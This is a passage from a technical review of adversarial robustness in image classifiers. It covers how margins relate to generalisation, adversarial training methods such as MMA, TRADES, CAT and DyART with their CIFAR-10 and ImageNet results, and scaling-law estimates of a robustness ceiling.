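But building this classifier requires every possible image of each class. With only the training images, it becomes an ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier, and a new picture of a cat may well be closer to a training picture of a dog than to any training picture of a cat. The theorem therefore shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists, but not that a network can learn it from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) concludes that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that generalise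 well to new data, and stresses that the amount of training data is important.

The separation also depends on which images are in the dataset. CIFAR-10 has few ambiguous pictures, but some images outside it lie between two classes, and even an ideal classifier would have a small radius around them.

### Do larger margins predict accuracy on new data?

For linear classifiers, theory links large margins to good accuracy on new data. If the same held for networks, one could predict test accuracy from the distance between the training images and the boundary, without a test set.

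*Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) found a strong correlation between margins and the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The measure used margins at several layers inside the network, and margins in the input space alone were not enough. The margins also had to be rescaled, since a network can scale the values in its internal layers up or down without changing any decision.

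*Input margins can predict generalization too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2023) tested whether input distances predict test accuracy in 550 networks from a public competition, divided into eight sets. Within each set, the paper ranked the networks by mean distance over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images and compared this ranking with the one by test accuracy. For most sets, the ordinary distance did not predict accuracy. This is consistent with adversarial training, which increases the distance to the boundary but can lower test accuracy.

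Mouton and colleagues suspected that the nearest boundary often lies in a direction irrelevant to new images. For example, the border pixels of MNIST are black in every training image, so a boundary that can be reached only by brightening those pixels should not affect ordinary digits. They therefore searched only along the first principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most, using between three and eight depending on the dataset.

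For the linear objective with weights (3, 4) and a margin of 2, the ordinary ℓ2 distance is 0.4. If the data vary mainly in the first entry and the perturbation is restricted to that entry, the distance rises to about 0.67, because only the first weight counts. For networks, Mouton and colleagues used a version of DeepFool that moves only within the chosen directions. These restricted distances predicted test accuracy better overall than ordinary input distances or distances in hidden layers, and calculating them took only one or two minutes per network. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) also concludes that input distances need no rescaling but must be restricted to be predictive in general.

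This result gives some support to Tanay and Griffin. If the nearest boundary often lies in directions where the data hardly vary, its distance can change a lot without affecting accuracy. The result is also compatible with Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' experiments, because a feature can separate the training images without being one of the few directions in which those images vary most.

*Neural Expansion* reports a much closer link between distance and accuracy. As an MNIST network trained, the average distance from training images to the boundary, measured towards other images of the same class, rose with test accuracy (correlation 0.99). Both quantities normally rise during training, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between fully trained networks.

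The same work also tried to change the distances during training. Encouraging correct decisions on perturbed training images raised test accuracy from 87.4% to 89.0% on MNIST and from 85.3% to 86.4% on Fashion-MNIST. Encouraging confident mistakes on them lowered it to 75.2% and 77.9%. The drop is expected because the network was trained to make errors right next to the training images. The gain is more informative, but extra training on altered images often improves accuracy anyway, so the larger distances may not be the cause.

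## Can training increase the perturbation a network tolerates?

Adversarial training is the standard way to increase the perturbation a network tolerates. On the small MNIST network that Carlini, Katz and colleagues verified exactly, it raised the mean distance to the nearest adversarial example about fourfold. But on CIFAR-10, even the best networks still fail on about a quarter of test images at the usual perturbation limit. One suspected reason is that the standard method trains networks to tolerate the same size of perturbation on every image.

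### Training at one fixed budget

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss within a budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Mądry and colleagues made this min-max problem the standard formulation. The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so PGD is used to approximate the solution. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, which keep their original labels. It runs the attack again for every batch because perturbations that fooled the network earlier may no longer work.

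The attack takes up most of the computation during training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Single-step attacks need much less, but You and Lee describe how they can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the single-step attack but suddenly loses its robustness to PGD. To prevent this, they keep the single-step attack but replace the loss with an upper bound on that loss, which also penalises any change in the logits between the original and the perturbed image.

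TRADES, a widely used variant, splits the loss into two parts. One rewards correct decisions on unaltered images, and the other penalises differences between the outputs for an image and its perturbed version. A constant β sets the balance between them.

### Why one budget does not suit every image

*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) shows a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird that looks something like a deer after each pixel is changed by at most 8/255. Training with changes of that size teaches the network to label both pictures "bird", so it may misclassify real deer that look similar. Other images keep their class under much larger changes, so 8/255 is needlessly small for them.

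This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are at least 0.212 apart, or about 54/255. They measured distances between images in the dataset, which does not include the deer-like picture.

*CAT* (Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two groups of points that a straight line can separate with a margin of 1.75 on each side. Training with a perturbation budget of 1 finds nearly the best line. With a budget of 4, no line can classify every point correctly under all allowed perturbations, and training finds a line that separates the groups badly.

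Training with a budget larger than an image's radius can shrink that radius. Suppose the objective at distance t in the worst direction is 1 − 2t, so the radius is 0.5. Training at a budget of 1 is meant to raise the objective at t = 1, where it is −1. An update that changes the objective to 0.4 − t raises that value to −0.6 but reduces the radius to 0.4.

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) proves a general result about how the training budget affects the radius. When the budget equals the radius, a successful update cannot shrink the radius. When the budget is smaller, training raises a lower bound on the radius. When it is larger, training raises only an upper bound, so the radius may grow or shrink.

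### MMA training

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) therefore uses each image's own distance to the decision boundary as its budget. ("Margin" here means this distance, not the logit margin.) Each training step works as follows:

1. Separate the images that the network misclassifies. They have no safe radius to enlarge, so the network trains on them unaltered.
2. Attack each of the other images with PGD, using the distance found for that image last time as the budget.
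3. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation, and use bisection along it to find the length at which the decision changes. If PGD failed, search farther out, and if it succeeded, search closer in.
4. Store this length for next time. If it is below a cap, d_max, add the boundary point to the batch with the image's correct label.
5. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy. Boundary points have a weight of two thirds, correctly classified originals one third, and misclassified images one.

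Lowering the loss at the boundary point enlarges the radius for a simple reason. The objective is zero at the nearest boundary point, x + δ*. Suppose a small update raises it there to Δ. That point is now on the correct side, and the boundary has moved away by about Δ divided by the slope of the objective there:

increase in r* ≈ Δ / (dual norm of ∇g at x + δ*).

For the linear objective with w = (3, 4) and g(x) = 2, the ℓ2 radius is 0.4. Adding 0.5 to the constant b raises the objective by 0.5 everywhere, so the radius grows by 0.5/5 = 0.1, to 0.5.

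The argument assumes that the nearest boundary point is unique and that the search has found it. Step 3 searches along only one direction, so it may find a more distant part of the boundary. Pushing that part away may not increase r*. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding the best perturbation. Ordinary adversarial training has the same limitation.

MMA training includes two changes meant to stabilise it. The first is to search for the boundary of a smoothed margin to which every rival class contributes, because the gradient of the ordinary logit margin jumps whenever a different rival takes the lead. The smoothed boundary is never farther away than the real one. The second adds the unaltered images to the loss, because training without them made the loss so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

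The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. Ding and colleagues attacked each network with PGD from ten random starts and with perturbations computed for the other networks.

| Training method | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed budget, 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 |
| Fixed budget, 24/255 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 | 10.0 |
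| Budget growing from 0 to 24/255 | 58.4 | 49.1 | 41.1 | 23.8 |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 |

With a fixed budget of 24/255, the network does little better than guessing. As the theory predicts, raising the budget gradually over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data) avoids this, because the budget starts smaller than most radii. MMA works even with a cap of 32/255, since the cap only limits which images are included. But TRADES, which uses a fixed budget, beats MMA at every tested budget up to 12/255.

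Ding and colleagues also used the DDN attack to track the ℓ2 distances from 500 training images to the decision boundary. Training with a fixed budget of 2.5 pushed some images more than 2.5 from the boundary but left 37.8% of them within 0.05 of it. MMA training left 20.4% that close.

A later test did not reproduce MMA's advantage. In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) retrained both methods on a larger scale and evaluated them with AutoAttack. At 8/255, MMA had 44.0% accuracy and plain adversarial training had 53.2%. MMA also scored lower at the other four budgets. They had tuned each method for its best result at 8/255, so poor tuning is an unlikely explanation. Plain adversarial training scored higher than in the original comparison, despite the stronger attack. The newer training recipe, which averages weights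 over time and stops early, may have helped it more than it helped MMA.

### Adapting the budget to each image

Balaji and colleagues adapt the perturbation budget for each image without searching for the boundary. Each time an image comes up in training, their method tries PGD with a slightly larger budget than the one stored for that image. The stored budget grows if this attack fails and shrinks if an attack succeeds even at the current budget. Training starts with a fixed budget for a few epochs, because an untrained network makes random predictions, which would quickly shrink every budget.

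On CIFAR-10, this raised a WideResNet's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images) from 86.9% to 91.3%, and its accuracy under 1,000-step PGD at 8/255 from 44.8% to 46.5%. On a smaller network, clean accuracy also rose, but robust accuracy fell by about one point. Images with small perturbation budgets tended to look ambiguous to people.

The trade-off is clearer on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 under ℓ∞ attacks that target a random wrong class. These attacks are easier to resist than untargeted ones.

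| Test budget | Fixed training budget of 16/255 | Adapted budgets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.0 | 62.7 |
| 4/255 | 50.9 | 61.5 |
| 8/255 | 49.1 | 54.6 |
| 12/255 | 44.7 | 39.9 |
| 16/255 | 35.8 | 22.7 |

Adapting the budgets raised accuracy by more than ten points at small test budgets and lowered it by 13 at the largest. Even the adapted version had much lower clean accuracy than the same network with ordinary training, which reached 75.8%.

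Customized adversarial training (CAT), by Cheng, Lei and colleagues, also gives each image its own budget but softens the labels as the budget grows. They argue that an image on the boundary between two classes should get a probability of one half for each, and that the network should not be trained to be certain there. At a budget of 8/255, about 31% of the label's weight moves from the correct class to a random mixture of classes. In their tests, neither adapting the budgets nor softening the labels helped much alone, but combining them did.

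Cheng and colleagues reported 73.4% accuracy for CAT under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 58.6% for the best earlier method. The same network scored only 61.9% under an attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss, so PGD with cross-entropy was missing many adversarial examples. A second version, trained on a mixture of both losses, scored 73.2% under PGD and 71.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, but its accuracy hardly changes at larger perturbation budgets, which can be a sign of gradient masking. In CAT's favour, transferred perturbations were less effective than direct attacks, and 500 PGD steps lowered accuracy by only about two points on a smaller network. Cheng and colleagues did not test with AutoAttack.

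### Training on an estimate of the distance

Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, avoid attacks during training altogether. They estimate the distance to each rival class with the linear formula that DeepFool uses. The loss penalises any image whose estimated distance is below a target γ:

max(0, γ − estimated distance),

where the distance is negative if the image is on the wrong side of the boundary. If the target is 1, a correct image at an estimated distance of 0.4 has a penalty of 0.6. If the image is 0.4 away on the wrong side, the penalty is 1.4. The same loss can apply to distances in hidden layers, and training took only 20% to 60% longer than usual.

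At ε = 0.1 on MNIST, the best of these networks kept 90% accuracy against perturbations computed for another network, compared with 67% for ordinary training. On ImageNet, accuracy under FGSM at the same budget rose from 33% with ordinary training to 44%. But Elsayed and colleagues tested only FGSM and its iterated form, and FGSM was clearly too weak. It left their ordinary ImageNet network with 33% accuracy, while Balaji and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet networks kept less than 1% under PGD at a far smaller budget of 4/255.

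The estimate uses the network's slope at the unaltered image, so training can raise the estimate by reducing that slope without moving the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues remark that methods relying on such local information had not achieved strong robustness.

### Following the boundary as it moves

Xu and colleagues measured how a training step changes individual images' distances to the decision boundary. They call the rate of this change the boundary's speed relative to the image, and calculate it with the formula used to explain MMA, extended to cover ℓ∞ as well. They use FAB to find the nearest boundary point.

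In two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one step of adversarial training at 8/255 moved the decision boundary towards some of the images it was supposed to make the network more robust on. Among the images in the batch closer than 8/255 to the boundary, 28.8% had a negative speed on one network and 29.4% on the other, meaning that the boundary was moving towards them.

Their method, DyART (dynamics-aware robust training), adds a cost for small distances to the ordinary loss. For an image at distance R, the cost is

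e^(−αR)/α if R is below a limit r₀, and 0 otherwise.

This penalty falls most steeply near R = 0, so training favors enlarging small distances over large ones. With the CIFAR-10 settings (α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255), the preference is mild, because the slope at R = 0 is only about 1.2 times the slope at the limit r₀. The limit has a larger effect, since images beyond it contribute nothing.

FAB is too slow for training because it needs a gradient for every class. DyART instead uses a smoothed boundary, much like MMA's, that needs only one gradient per step. Among the images closest to the boundary, DyART cut the share with negative speed from 29.2% to 15.3% on the ordinarily trained network.

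The gain in final accuracy was smaller. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with ℓ∞ budgets, in percent. GAIRAT and MAIL-TRADES also give more weight to vulnerable images. GAIRAT measures vulnerability by the number of attack steps needed to change the decision, while MAIL-TRADES uses the logit margin.

| Training method | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
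| Fixed budget | 85.7 | 71.2 | 53.2 | 16.1 |
| TRADES | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.3 | 21.6 |
| MMA | 83.2 | 64.4 | 44.0 | 13.8 |
| GAIRAT | 86.6 | 64.6 | 38.2 | 7.6 |
| MAIL-TRADES | 84.0 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 17.0 |
| DyART | 85.6 | 71.7 | 54.7 | 20.8 |

DyART is only 1.5 points ahead of training with a fixed budget at 8/255, and three of the methods designed around vulnerable images did worse than fixed-budget training. Adding generated images to the training data helped far more, raising DyART's robust accuracy to 63.9%.

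### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

More data and larger networks account for most of the recent progress. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained vision transformers with TRADES on 50 million images from a diffusion model. In a shorter test, they got 56.9% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 by training on real CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.8% by training on a mixture with 90% generated images.

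The table compares their largest network with earlier results under AutoAttack, in percent.

| Network | Dataset | Norm and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier RobustBench leader | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.3 | 71.1 |
| WideResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| Transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.8 | 75.0 |
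| Transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 97.0 | 86.1 |
| Transformer of Wu, Song and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 82.5 | 44.1 |

Wu and colleagues report an improvement of 3.9 points on CIFAR-10 over the earlier leader, but their lead over the WideResNet is 1.3 points. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed that WideResNet as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, transformers already held the top places before this work.

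Adversarial training now lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 less than it once did. In Balaji and colleagues' experiments, fixed-budget training lowered a WideResNet's clean accuracy from 95.5% to 86.9%. The 2025 transformer reaches 95.8%, about the same as the ordinary WideResNet, although the best ordinary networks are close to 100%. *VanillaBench* (2026) cautions that comparisons with leaderboards of ordinary networks mix the effect of adversarial training with differences in architecture.

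Training now takes more computation than it used to. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The transformer reached 72.2% after 2,000 epochs and 75.0% after 10,000, so five times as much training added only 2.8 percentage points.

### Evidence for a ceiling

To find out how far scaling could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They then fitted formulas such as

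loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. They let B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and E remains. With perfect generated images, the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90% at 8/255.

Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. This estimate extrapolates across roughly nine orders of magnitude and covers only WideResNets trained with one method. The fits are more useful at realistic scales, where they showed that earlier top-performing networks were too large for their training data. A network with less than a third as many parameters then beat the previous best with the same training compute.

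A small human test independently supports the 90% figure. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the perturbed versions of those images and were right about 64% of the time. If people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%.

The close agreement between the two figures may be partly a coincidence. The labellers also mislabelled roughly 11% to 15% of the unaltered versions, so three or four points of the human error come from pictures that are hard without any attack. The perturbations were designed to fool the network, not the labellers, and an attack that targeted people directly might lower their accuracy further.

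Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid, meaning that the labellers and GPT-4 mostly failed to recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed which object the image showed. The rest showed no clear object. This supports Balaji and colleagues' claim that a perturbation of 8/255 is too large for some images.

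Yang and colleagues' theorem implies that a classifier could score 100% on the CIFAR-10 test set at 8/255 despite the invalid images, because the classes are far enough apart. Such a classifier would have to give the original label even to pictures that now show something else, which is the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. The ceiling therefore applies only to networks that label images as people do. Those networks must fail on the images repainted as another class, which make up about 3% of the test set. For images with no clear object, the right answer is debatable.

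### Better threat models or larger radii?

Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that researchers should change the threat model, which defines what an attacker may do, so that an attack counts only if the perturbed image still shows its original class. As a first step, they removed the 727 invalid images from the test, which raised the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%.

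Such a rule is hard to automate because, like the ideal distance that Tramèr and colleagues considered, it would require a perfect classifier. Removing a fixed list of images is practical, but the list depends on the network under attack. Against a different network, AutoAttack could find other perturbations, including invalid ones for images not on the list. Preliminary results suggest that PGD also creates invalid images during training, so the network may learn from pictures with the wrong label. Smaller budgets for ambiguous images would reduce this problem, but methods that adapt budgets have so far gained little under AutoAttack.

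Networks would still need to tolerate larger perturbations under a better threat model. Of the 2,629 images on which the best WideResNet failed, 1,902 were still recognisable, and the remaining gap to human accuracy on valid images is 17 points.
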